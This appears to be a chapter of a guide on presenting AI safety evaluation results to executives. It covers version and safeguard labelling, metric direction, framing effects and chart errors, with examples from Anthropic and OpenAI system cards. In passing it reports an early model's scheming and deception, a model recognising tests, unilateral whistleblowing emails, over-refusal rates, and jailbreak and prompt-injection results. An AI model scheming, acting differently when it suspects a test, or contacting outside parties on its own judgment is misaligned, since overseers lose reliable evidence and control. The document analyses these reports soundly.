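The operators had a similar problem with the water level. They habitually kept the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, within set limits. They feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was above the water for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water on.

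Designers must label an indicator with what it senses. If the light had been labelled "close signal sent", operators would have had reason to ask whether the valve had closed. A sensor on the valve itself would have been better still. People who write safety reports can always label a measurement accurately, but they often cannot measure the behavior they care about, because nobody can directly observe how a model will behave with millions of users. Accurate labels therefore matter more in safety reports than they did at the power station.

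### Which model did the testers use?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, covers two products with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

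Unless it specifies otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final version of one product or the other. But some of the most important evidence in the card comes from something else:

| Evidence | What the testers used |
|---|---|
| Expert and automated tests on known biological weapons | An earlier version that would help with harmful requests |
| Cyber capability tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Early versions of Mythos 5 |
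| Public contest to break the cyber safeguards, with about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards |
| Misuse tests with safeguards on | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over in more than half of the transcripts |

There are good reasons for most of these choices. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will get a low score on a virology test whatever it knows, so biology testers need a version that does not refuse. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. The missing comparison would matter more if the whole biology judgement depended on the earlier version, but Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for the exercise that gave the strongest sign of danger from novel weapons.

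The public contest is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than its 100,000 attempts suggest, because it was run on a different model. One of the two layers of protection monitors a model's internal activity, so engineers have to train it separately for each model. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. A summary that reported "100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak" under Fable 5's name would present another model's result as Fable 5's.

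Even the people who prepare a report can mix up the versions it covers. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card. Two weeks later, it corrected its description of a design benchmark, which had included a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests.

The Claude 4 system card of May 2025 contains a more serious case. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later version that Apollo had not tested, and said it believed Apollo's findings on that version would have been more reassuring. Critics replied that a developer who trains a model until it passes the developer's own tests will always believe this. One of the people who wrote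 the assessment answered that Anthropic had not trained hard against those tests, and that the case for release rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's warning. But Apollo tested only an early version of the model, so the warning did not apply directly to the released version, and nobody could say that the released version had passed Apollo's test. An executive needs to see this on the same line as the result, for example "Apollo Research, early version only; final version not tested by Apollo".

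### What "with safeguards" covers

A label such as "safeguards on" is too vague because a product can have several safeguards, each for a different problem. When Anthropic tested single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. Fable 5's extra classifiers made no visible difference, probably because they cover only a few subjects.

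A system prompt, the standing instructions that an app gives a model, made a much bigger difference in some tests. Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 58% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm when testers reached it through the API, which outside developers use to build their own products. The figure was 96% with the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai app, so an executive approving both uses needs to see both figures.

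Safeguards can also change which model does the work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, safeguards were triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task, so the lower score does not by itself show that Fable 5 is worse at coding. Anthropic reports the 20.9% figure in the same sentence as the score, where readers need it to interpret the result.

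### Comparisons that no longer work

Executives often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its prompts about violence to put less emphasis on arguments that justify violence and more on practical planning. It warns that the scores it now gives for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. Someone who compares the new model's score with the old model's score from an earlier card may be comparing results on different questions.

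Results in the same table can also be hard to compare. Opus 4.8 can answer with or without written reasoning, called thinking, and its score averages the two settings. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always use thinking, so their scores cover only that setting. Opus 4.8's harmless response rate is 97.46%, with a margin of error of 0.13 points, slightly higher than Mythos 5's. The margin of error accounts for chance but not for the difference in settings, so the table doesn't show which model is safer under the same conditions.

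An unsuitable version of a test can hide a real change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader would still have concluded that nothing had changed.

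Reed and colleagues also added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had compared only with its own earlier models. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. This comparison is far more informative than one with earlier models, but the virology experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. The researchers disclose this under their chart, where many readers will miss it.

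### Results that are not there

Anthropic gives no cyber capability scores for Fable 5 because, it says, the classifiers block these tests so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. That is plausible, since the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts in one test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code. But they flagged them after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5, the stronger model, had usually been working for a while. A measured score would have shown whether those turns affected the result. A report should mark such a result as "inferred from Opus 4.8" instead of leaving the score blank.

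Anthropic also skipped Cybench, an older hacking benchmark, because models now do so well on it that it no longer registers improvements. The UK AI Security Institute was still attacking Fable 5's cyber safeguards at release. Within a few hours, its testers had found a way to get answers to single hacking questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. A dash in a table hides whether a test was skipped because it was too easy or was still unfinished, and an executive should ask very different questions in each case. Anthropic handles some gaps well, such as by explaining that Mythos 5 has no claude.ai result because the model is not available there.

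Readers can't tell from the final report alone that a test is missing if the company never mentioned it. The simplest protection is to list the planned tests before running them and keep a row for each in the report, even if the row gives only the reason there is no result. Few test creators publish such a plan. A public database of AI evaluations, described below, has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and that field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

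### A model that may recognise the test

In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and worked out what the test was probably designed to check. The result is a fair measure of how Mythos 5 behaves when it suspects a test, but it may not show how the model would behave in a real pharmacy.

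To find out how much this matters, Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity and also asked the model directly. The methods agreed only weakly, but all gave high rates of test recognition. In 200 scenarios, the researchers then suppressed three internal patterns linked to recognising a test. With one suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suppressing the other two had smaller, less consistent effects. As a check, the researchers also suppressed some meaningless patterns, which changed misbehaviour by a similar amount. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that test recognition undermined its overall conclusions, partly because the model had behaved much as expected in real use inside the company.

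The experiment supports some caution but does not show how a report could correct its scores. A report can instead print the rate of test recognition beside each behaviour score and show the most realistic scenarios separately. Anthropic found the least recognition in scenarios built from its employees' real coding sessions, so those results deserve more weight than an average over all scenarios.

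### Results before and after the safeguards

Pre-mitigation tests run a model without its safeguards to estimate how much harm it could do if someone broke the safeguards or stole the weights. Post-mitigation tests run the model with its safeguards to show how well they work. Neither result can replace the other, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a paper for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI.

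To illustrate the point, they measured four models' knowledge of weapons-related chemistry, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

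The accuracy scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o complied far more often. A reader who sees only compliance might treat o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike and miss that o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present this comparison as a demonstration, not a safety assessment. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured accuracy on the public models, using questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Labeling the accuracy column "pre-mitigation capability" would therefore break the rule from Three Mile Island.

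In a July 2025 comparison of developers, only OpenAI's report on o1 gave both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results in detail. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but did not clearly define those versions and reported no post-mitigation results. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered a single vague sentence on Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

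Anthropic's practice had changed by June 2026, at least for cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of simpler hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The difference between 88.4% and 5% does not measure the effect of the safeguards, because the two tests used different tasks.

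The biology part of the same card is less complete. It reports many tests of what the model can do without safeguards, but unlike the cybersecurity part, it has no section on attempts to break the safeguards. Anthropic judges that the biology safeguards keep the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", and refers readers to its most recent risk report for the reasons. An executive who approves a release from the card alone therefore does so without seeing the evidence for that judgment.

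### What the reporting templates require

Several groups have listed what a report should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances of a test, including who ran it and who paid for it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built the public database mentioned above, which collects benchmark results and flags what is missing. It is separate from EvalCards, an earlier template that, according to their comparison, covers only part of what a report needs and has no separate views for different readers.

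| | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Model alone or with added tools | Standardised name |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test | Whether testers had access with or without them | Not among the basic fields for repeating a test |
| Method | Question type, scoring, an example, techniques for drawing out ability | Procedure, and why it suits the purpose | Model settings and test software |
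| Testers | Who or what graded the answers | Expertise, selection, pay | Developer or outside party |
| Doubts | Margin of error, disagreements, what would overturn the conclusion | Assumptions, limitations, when the result expires | Missing fields, conflicting scores |

STREAM comes closest to covering what people need to know for a release decision, because it requires reports to state the exact model version and the active safeguards. It is weaker on independence, where Audit Cards are strongest. STREAM also grades only the evaluations that appear in a report, so a company could leave out a test with embarrassing results without lowering its score.

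All three groups found large gaps in published reports. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because they were among the most detailed available. Seven of the 23 criteria that applied were not met by any report. For example, none gave a sample question, described fully how testers had drawn out the model's ability, or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. But each of the other 16 was partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

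Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for describing their access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the company chose and paid them. A reader of a typical report could not tell how long an outside evaluator had to test the model, or whether they tested the public version or one without safeguards.

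The figures from Reuel and colleagues look the worst. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and developers supplied none. But the setting most often missing was the maximum length of the model's output, which an executive can usually do without. Their database also draws partly on leaderboards, so it may miss settings that a developer gave only in a long document. For a decision-maker, it is more worrying that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, leaving nothing to check it against.

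### One result, before and after

The self-harm result for Fable 5 shows what the fields add. A dashboard might display it like this:

> Suicide and self-harm conversations: 96%

With the fields filled in from Anthropic's card, the record behind that number becomes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, final version, thinking on |
| Safeguards | Classifiers on, Opus 4.8 as fallback, near-final claude.ai system prompt |
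| Measure | Share of conversations with appropriate responses throughout (higher is better) |
| Method | A Claude model plays the user, following instructions from Anthropic's policy experts |
| Margin | 6 points either way |
| Without the system prompt | 58%, with a margin of 14 points |
| Comparison | Opus 4.8: 85% with the system prompt, 61% without, averaged over two thinking settings |
| Tester | Anthropic |
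| Remaining problem | The model sometimes endorses self-harm as a way of coping, and the system prompt did less to correct this |

The card's results table omits the number of conversations, but a reader can estimate it. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the number is roughly 1.96² × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.14², or about 48. With so few conversations, a difference of a few points between two models on this test means very little, but the gap between 58% and 96% is much too large to be chance. The company should print the number so that readers don't have to estimate it.

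The dashboard can then show a better line:

> Suicide and self-harm conversations, Fable 5: 96% appropriate on claude.ai, 58% through the API without a system prompt (Anthropic's own test, about 50 conversations each)

The original line gave an executive no reason to act. The new one raises the question of what Anthropic should require from developers who build on the API. In the card, Anthropic encourages but does not require them to add comparable safeguards.

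### Keeping the report readable

Anthropic's card is already more than 300 pages long, and a company that applied every STREAM criterion to the 40 results in the earlier worked example would have to fill in several hundred entries. Executives would be right to object if they were sent all of it.

The better templates deal with this by keeping the full record separate from what each reader sees. Reuel and colleagues show the same data in two ways. The default is a plain summary for people such as regulators, and researchers can open a view with every setting. If a setting is missing, the researcher sees its name and the regulator sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The design came partly from interviews with 12 people (10 in the abstract). Those interviewed liked it, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether people understand the summary correctly,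 and any such display needs that kind of test.

A company can also use layers to hide bad news, since few executives will open the second one. Any detail that could change the decision should therefore appear in the short line. By that test, "early version only" belongs beside Apollo's finding, and the 58% belongs beside the 96%. The maximum output length can stay in the record unless it cut off the model's answers.

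In the worked example, only the ten results that can call for a response would need such a line. The information results could share one heading that gives the usual version and safeguards, with any exceptions marked. Anthropic's card states a similar default only once, on page 13, so someone who receives a single table by email won't see it. Each table should therefore include the default.

Some details, such as a realistic question about making a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish at all. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The executives who approve the release can usually see the details, so secrecy is a reason to shorten only the public report.

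## Making clear whether a high number is good or bad

Some American hospital reports show how long patients stay and how many return after going home. Report writers treat long stays and frequent returns as signs of poor care. Hibbard and Sofaer write in *Best Practices in Public Reporting No. 1*, a guide for a US government health agency, that many readers see them as good signs because they think the hospital lets patients stay as long as they need. These readers know what the hospital counted but are wrong about whether a high number is good or bad, which could lead them to choose the worst hospital on the list.

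Metric polarity is whether a higher value of a measure is better or worse for safety. It is hard to track in a safety report because some measures are ones the company wants to be high and others are ones it wants to be low. For some results, people also disagree about which direction is good.

### Neighbouring tables with opposite directions

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response. Higher is better, and Opus 4.8 scores 98.79% on claude.ai. The next table covers the same models in almost the same layout, but it gives the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Lower is better in this table, and Opus 4.8 scores 0.49%.

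Few people will misread these two tables, because Anthropic gives the direction in each caption and the extreme values make it fairly obvious. Mistakes are more likely when a report uses the same term for a good result and a bad one. The over-refusal table has a column headed "Overall refusal rate", where a refusal is a fault. In a later test, where users ask the model to do harmful tasks on a computer, Mythos 5 has a "refusal rate" of 85.71%, and a refusal is what Anthropic wants. If someone pastes both figures into a slide without their captions, the audience can't tell that a high refusal rate is bad in the first test and good in the second.

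In some tables, a higher number is better in one column and worse in the next. In the child safety table, higher is better in the first and third columns of results, and lower is better in the second and fourth. On a test of social bias, the best score is the one closest to zero, so the better of two scores can be the higher or the lower one. On questions that give enough information to answer, Sonnet 4.6's −0.67 is better than Mythos 5's −1.80, while on ambiguous questions, Mythos 5's 0.10 is better than Sonnet 4.6's 1.41.

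Anthropic evidently noticed the problem. In the summary, it reports that Mythos 5 had "the lowest—that is, best" result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. The explanation adds only a few words, and it stays with the result when someone quotes the sentence.

### Scores that measure both progress and danger

Take the Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

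Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "significantly outperforms" Opus 4.8. That is an improvement for the partners who use Mythos 5 to find and fix holes in important software, but to an executive who wants to know what a thief could do with the model's weights, the same result means that attacks work ten times as often. No single arrow showing whether higher is better or worse would be right for both readers, so the report has to state which question it is using the number to answer.

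Anthropic does this well for a test in which models without harmlessness training run fake political campaigns on simulated social media. Opus 4.8 completed 73.3% of the steps in a voter suppression campaign, and Mythos 5 completed 67.1%. Anthropic explains in the caption that a higher score means greater capability and therefore more potential help to a malicious actor, so readers can see that Opus 4.8's higher score is not a better safety result. The Firefox result could include a similar explanation.

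A dashboard is more useful if it shows how close a capability score is to the threshold at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, instead of marking every rise as bad. Each new model tends to be more capable, so marking every rise as bad would produce a warning at nearly every release.

### Behaviours with no agreed good direction

Anthropic also runs an automated audit, in which one AI model probes another in about 2,900 simulated sessions and a third model scores the behaviour on several dozen scales. In the charts, arrows mark only the behaviours for which a higher or lower rate is "clearly better". This is sensible because the better direction is debatable for some behaviours.

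Whistleblowing is one example. In rare cases, Mythos 5 tries to email a company's board or the financial regulator when it suspects fraud. Anthropic lists this as a concern and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. Investors in a fraudulent company might welcome the email, but an honest company whose accounts the model had misread would not.

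A model that mentions less often that it may be in a test could be recognising fewer tests, or recognising just as many and saying so less often. The second would make its test results harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 almost never states its internal reasoning about how a grader will judge it, so a low rate of mentions is not reassuring on its own.

Whether a high number is good or bad can be doubtful even when it looks obvious. On a test of political even-handedness, Anthropic treats fewer refusals as better, and Fable 5 refused more often than other recent models. Staff found that most of the refusals were responses to requests for one-sided essays or for the model's own political opinion. The model had often supplied a balanced overview, or an outline followed by counterarguments, which a regulator might well prefer to a one-sided essay.

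When a measure has no agreed direction, a report should print "no agreed direction" instead of leaving the space blank, since readers may take a blank for an oversight. It should also say what would make a rise good or bad. In the audit, the level of a score also means less than it appears to, because Anthropic scores every session on every scale, whatever the session was about, so the averages depend partly on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic recommends using the averages mainly to compare models.

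### How wording changes a decision

Even readers who know which direction is good can react differently to the same fact when it is worded differently. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) tested this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* by asking 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. The essay *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains that surgery offered a clear advantage over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk.

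Some people were given each treatment's results as the chance of living, and others as the chance of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living. The physicians' result matters most for a release committee, because their training should have helped them see that the two versions were equivalent. But nobody in the experiment was making a real decision, and surgery also became more attractive when the treatments were named or when the results were given as life expectancy instead of probabilities.

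Later evidence supports this. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw only death rates chose surgery less often than those who saw survival rates. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency medicine outside hospitals, includes three studies that reported framing effects. One found examples in 5 of its 10 interviews, which suggests that these effects occur in practice but cannot show how often.

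A safety score usually describes one quality of one product, so experiments on attribute framing, which vary the wording for a single quality, are a closer match. People find the same ground beef tastier when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat", according to The Jury Expert (2011), a publication for trial consultants. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, participants rated a drug more highly when they read that it had helped 70 out of 100 patients than when they read that it had not helped 30. The same effect probably makes "98.5% harmless" sound better than "1.5% harmful".

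*Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1988) came closest to addressing the problem of success and failure rates. According to adambrown.info's study notes, *Quattrone and Tversky*, some students judged an economic policy from the employment rate and others from the unemployment rate. The two groups answered differently even though the outcomes were the same.

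Framing does not always shift choices in the same direction, so a report writer cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment. Quattrone and Tversky's respondents avoided risks when the outcomes looked like gains. But in the cancer experiment, people were more willing to take the immediate risk of surgery when they read about survival. *numbers do not add up* (2021) set out to explain this reversal. One plausible reason is that survival figures make the operation itself seem safer.

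Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments on how 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In one, presenting information so that higher numbers were better improved both understanding and choices, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. The researchers' summary does not give the size of the improvement, and the participants were members of the public, not executives.

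It is dangerous to turn a chart's vertical axis upside down to make good news go up. PolicyViz's *the inverted vertical axes* (2020) discusses two well-known charts with inverted axes, one about Iraq and one about gun deaths. On an inverted axis, a line showing rising deaths slopes downwards, so anyone who doesn't check the axis sees an improvement, whereas a shortened axis would exaggerate the increase.

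Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) tested both kinds of distortion in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*. Ezera (2016) reports that the study had 330 participants and found that the distortions caused major misreadings. A company that wants a rising line should therefore change the measure, for example from "attacks that worked" to "attacks that failed", and leave the axis alone.

### When 98.51% and 98.79% are not a tie

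On claude.ai, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 98.51% of Anthropic's harmful test requests and Opus 4.8 to 98.79%, which most executives would call a tie. Equivalently, Fable 5 helped with 1.49% of the harmful requests and Opus 4.8 with 1.21%, so Fable 5 failed about 23% more often. Both descriptions are accurate and reflect the same gap of 0.28 percentage points, or 28 extra failures in 10,000 requests.

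The gap could be due to chance, depending on what the margins of error represent. They are 0.14 points for Fable 5 and 0.09 for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic does not define them in that part of the card. If they are 95% intervals, like those on the card's audit charts, the margin on the difference is √(0.14² + 0.09²), or about 0.17 points. The true gap would then probably lie between 0.11 and 0.45 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But some researchers print one standard error, which is about half as wide as a 95% margin. If Anthropic did so, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 0.33 points, and there might be no gap.

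The self-harm results suggest that the margins are 95% intervals. For Fable 5 on claude.ai, Anthropic reports 96% with a margin of 6 points. If that margin were one standard error, the test would have had only about 11 conversations (0.96 × 0.04 / 0.06²). With 11 conversations, the score could be 91% (10 good conversations) or 100% (all 11), but not 96%, unless Anthropic averaged repeated runs. A company could define the margin under the table so that readers don't have to work it out.

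If the margins are 95% intervals, Fable 5 had between 9% and 39% more failures, so "23% more" sounds more precise than it is. The margins also don't account for the difference in thinking settings between the two models.

The 1.49% and 1.21% figures are failure rates on requests chosen by Anthropic's staff, not the rates at which real users come to harm. Real users ask about different things in different proportions. The figures also count every failure equally, whether the response was mildly unwise or gave someone a usable plan.

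Real attackers can also try again. The security company Gray Swan measured how often hidden instructions took control of a model. On the first attempt, the chance of success was 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. The first-attempt figure alone would hide that Opus 4.8 was twice as vulnerable as Mythos 5 after 100 attempts, so a report should give the number of attempts. It should also use the phrase "of our test requests" rather than "of requests", which sounds like a claim about real-world use.

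### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to name each measure after what it counts. Readers can tell "harmless requests refused" from "harmful tasks refused" without a caption, and the name usually stays with the number when someone copies it into a slide. "Attacks that worked" is a clearer name than "attack success rate", because the success is the attacker's.

It also helps to use one direction in each table. AHRQ's *Explaining Comparisons of Health Care Quality Scores* recommends this where possible and otherwise a plain statement of which direction is better. Anthropic does it in a test of Claude Code, its coding tool, by reporting how often a model refused malicious requests and how often it succeeded with permitted ones. Higher is better in both columns:

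| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |

The directions are clear, but the differences look small. The same results can also run the other way:

| Model (lower is better) | Malicious requests not refused | Permitted requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9.75% | 0.36% |
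| Opus 4.8 | 4.76% | 5.16% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.59% | 8.88% |

The second table makes it obvious that Mythos 5 complied with about twice as many malicious requests as either of the other models. Anthropic describes the difference as "slightly more frequently", which seems much less reasonable next to compliance rates of 10% and 5% than next to refusal rates of 90% and 95%.

These columns also show why harmful compliance and over-refusal should be reported together. A model could score perfectly on harmful compliance by refusing everything, which would make it useless, or on over-refusal by refusing nothing. Mythos 5 complied with more malicious requests than Opus 4.8 but refused far fewer permitted ones. The executive should judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, based on how much damage the malicious requests could do.

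Averaging the two columns would hide the choice, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 make opposite mistakes but have nearly the same average success rate (94.9% and 95.0%). In the summary of its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the two kinds of mistake separately in one sentence, stating that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

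Arrows are compact but ambiguous. Beside a measure's name, as in the audit charts, an upward arrow can mean that higher is better. On a dashboard, it usually means the number has gone up. If the number of successful attacks has risen, an upward arrow might look like good news. Adding "fewer is better" makes the meaning clear. AHRQ gives an example of wording, which developers tested on readers, for a graph of deaths after heart attacks. The text tells people to look for the hospital with fewer deaths and explains that a shorter bar means a lower number.

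Bold type shows which score is best but not how much better it is. In the Claude Code table, Anthropic bolds the best score in each column and warns that it has ignored the margin of error. It therefore bolds Mythos Preview's 95.41% for refusing malicious requests, although Opus 4.8 scored 95.24%. Anthropic tested each model on 61 malicious prompts, ten times each, so the lead amounts to about one refusal in 610. A company should bold a score only if its lead is larger than chance would explain, and should not bold scores for dangerous capabilities at all.

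Readers who see both the success rate and the failure rate may still give more weight to the reassuring one, even though showing both seems the fairest solution. In the surgery experiment described in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates were also more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. Showing both rates makes a table longer too, so it is better to do it only for the few results that could change the decision.

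Most safety tables work best with one column of failures per measure, labeled with a plain name and the words "fewer is better". Peters and colleagues, however, found that people understand figures more easily when higher is better, which is a reason to test the table on executives before relying on it. But their participants only had to rank hospitals to choose the better one. An executive approving a model also has to judge how much failure to accept, and would have to work out the failure rate if the table gave only a success rate.

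### The objection that failure rates exaggerate

Reporting a failure rate can make a trivial difference look serious. An executive who would ignore the difference between safety scores of 98.51% and 98.79% might delay a product over "23% more harmful responses", even though 28 extra failures in 10,000 test requests may not justify a delay.

There is good evidence that the way a number is presented affects how people judge it. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study in which few patients with high blood pressure would have refused treatment when they read about its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but 23% would have refused when they read about the absolute reduction. Relative figures also sway health professionals more easily. The Jury Expert explains that people judge a difference against the whole range of values, so 0.28 points seems larger on a scale from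 0 to 2 than on one from 0 to 100.

The evidence mainly supports avoiding relative figures. A company can report failure counts without them, for example by writing "149 and 121 in 10,000". Relative figures are especially misleading near zero. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of harmless requests and Fable 5 refused 0.01%, so Mythos 5 refused "three times as many". The margins of error are 0.02 and 0.01 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

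Counts can also mislead. Burson, Larrick and Lynch found that people distinguish more sharply between options when the numbers are larger, for example when a price is given per year instead of per month. Pedersen (2016), in *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences*, describes an experiment in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 in 100, even though the second death rate is almost twice as high.

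Pedersen then tested the effect on 1,007 Danes, who chose between keeping things as they were and paying more tax for better education. Some read that 8 in every 100 young people do not complete an education, others that 5,600 out of 70,000 do not. The tax was described as either 3,000 kroner a year or 250 a month. These changes had large effects on preferences, mostly regardless of how good people were with numbers, so even a highly numerate committee should not assume it is immune. A report should use the same denominator throughout, such as 10,000, and choose it before the results arrive.

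Reporting the success rate is also a framing choice, though the objection treats it as neutral. If "23% more" exaggerates the gap on claude.ai, "slightly more frequently" understates the gap on Claude Code. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer success rates, so it should choose between success and failure rates before testing and keep to that choice whether the results are good or bad.

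Readers also need help judging small differences. AHRQ suggests telling them to look for differences of a stated number of points or more, because "small" means different things to different people. On the claude.ai test, that number would be about 0.17 points if the printed margins are 95% intervals. Hibbard and Sofaer advise against showing confidence intervals to the public at all, because people tend to discount information that comes with uncertainty. They would use the intervals only to sort hospitals into levels. Executives should be able to see the margins in the full record, but the short line can just state whether chance would explain the difference.

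A difference that is real may still not require action. Suppose the company had set a limit of 200 harmful responses in 10,000 before testing. The report could then show:

Fewer is better on both of these measures from Claude.ai tests. Fable 5 helped with 149 harmful requests per 10,000 and Opus 4.8 helped with 121, against a limit of 200. That difference is larger than chance would explain. Both models refused 49 harmless requests per 10,000.

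Fable 5 is within the limit, so the difference does not block the release. If the limit were 130, Fable 5's result of 149 would block the release, even if the summary described the model as 98.51% harmless.

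## Drawing charts and choosing colours

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream that used bar charts to compare it with older models. At least two of the charts were wrong. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, found one at 5:00 in the video and the other at 30:30.

The first chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% and 30.8%, but their bars were the same height. Kellogg wrote in a post at the time that GPT-5's bar had two parts, 52.8% without thinking and another 22.1 points with it, for a total of 74.9%. Landymore reported in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that the 52.8% part alone was nearly twice as tall as the bar for 69.1%.

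The second chart showed how often the models were deceptive on coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

The label on the deception chart made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured, but the bars were right. OpenAI's corrected chart gives GPT-5 a rate of 16.5%, according to PC Gamer, and 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, which matches the bars in the livestream. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported the opposite, that the charts had made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

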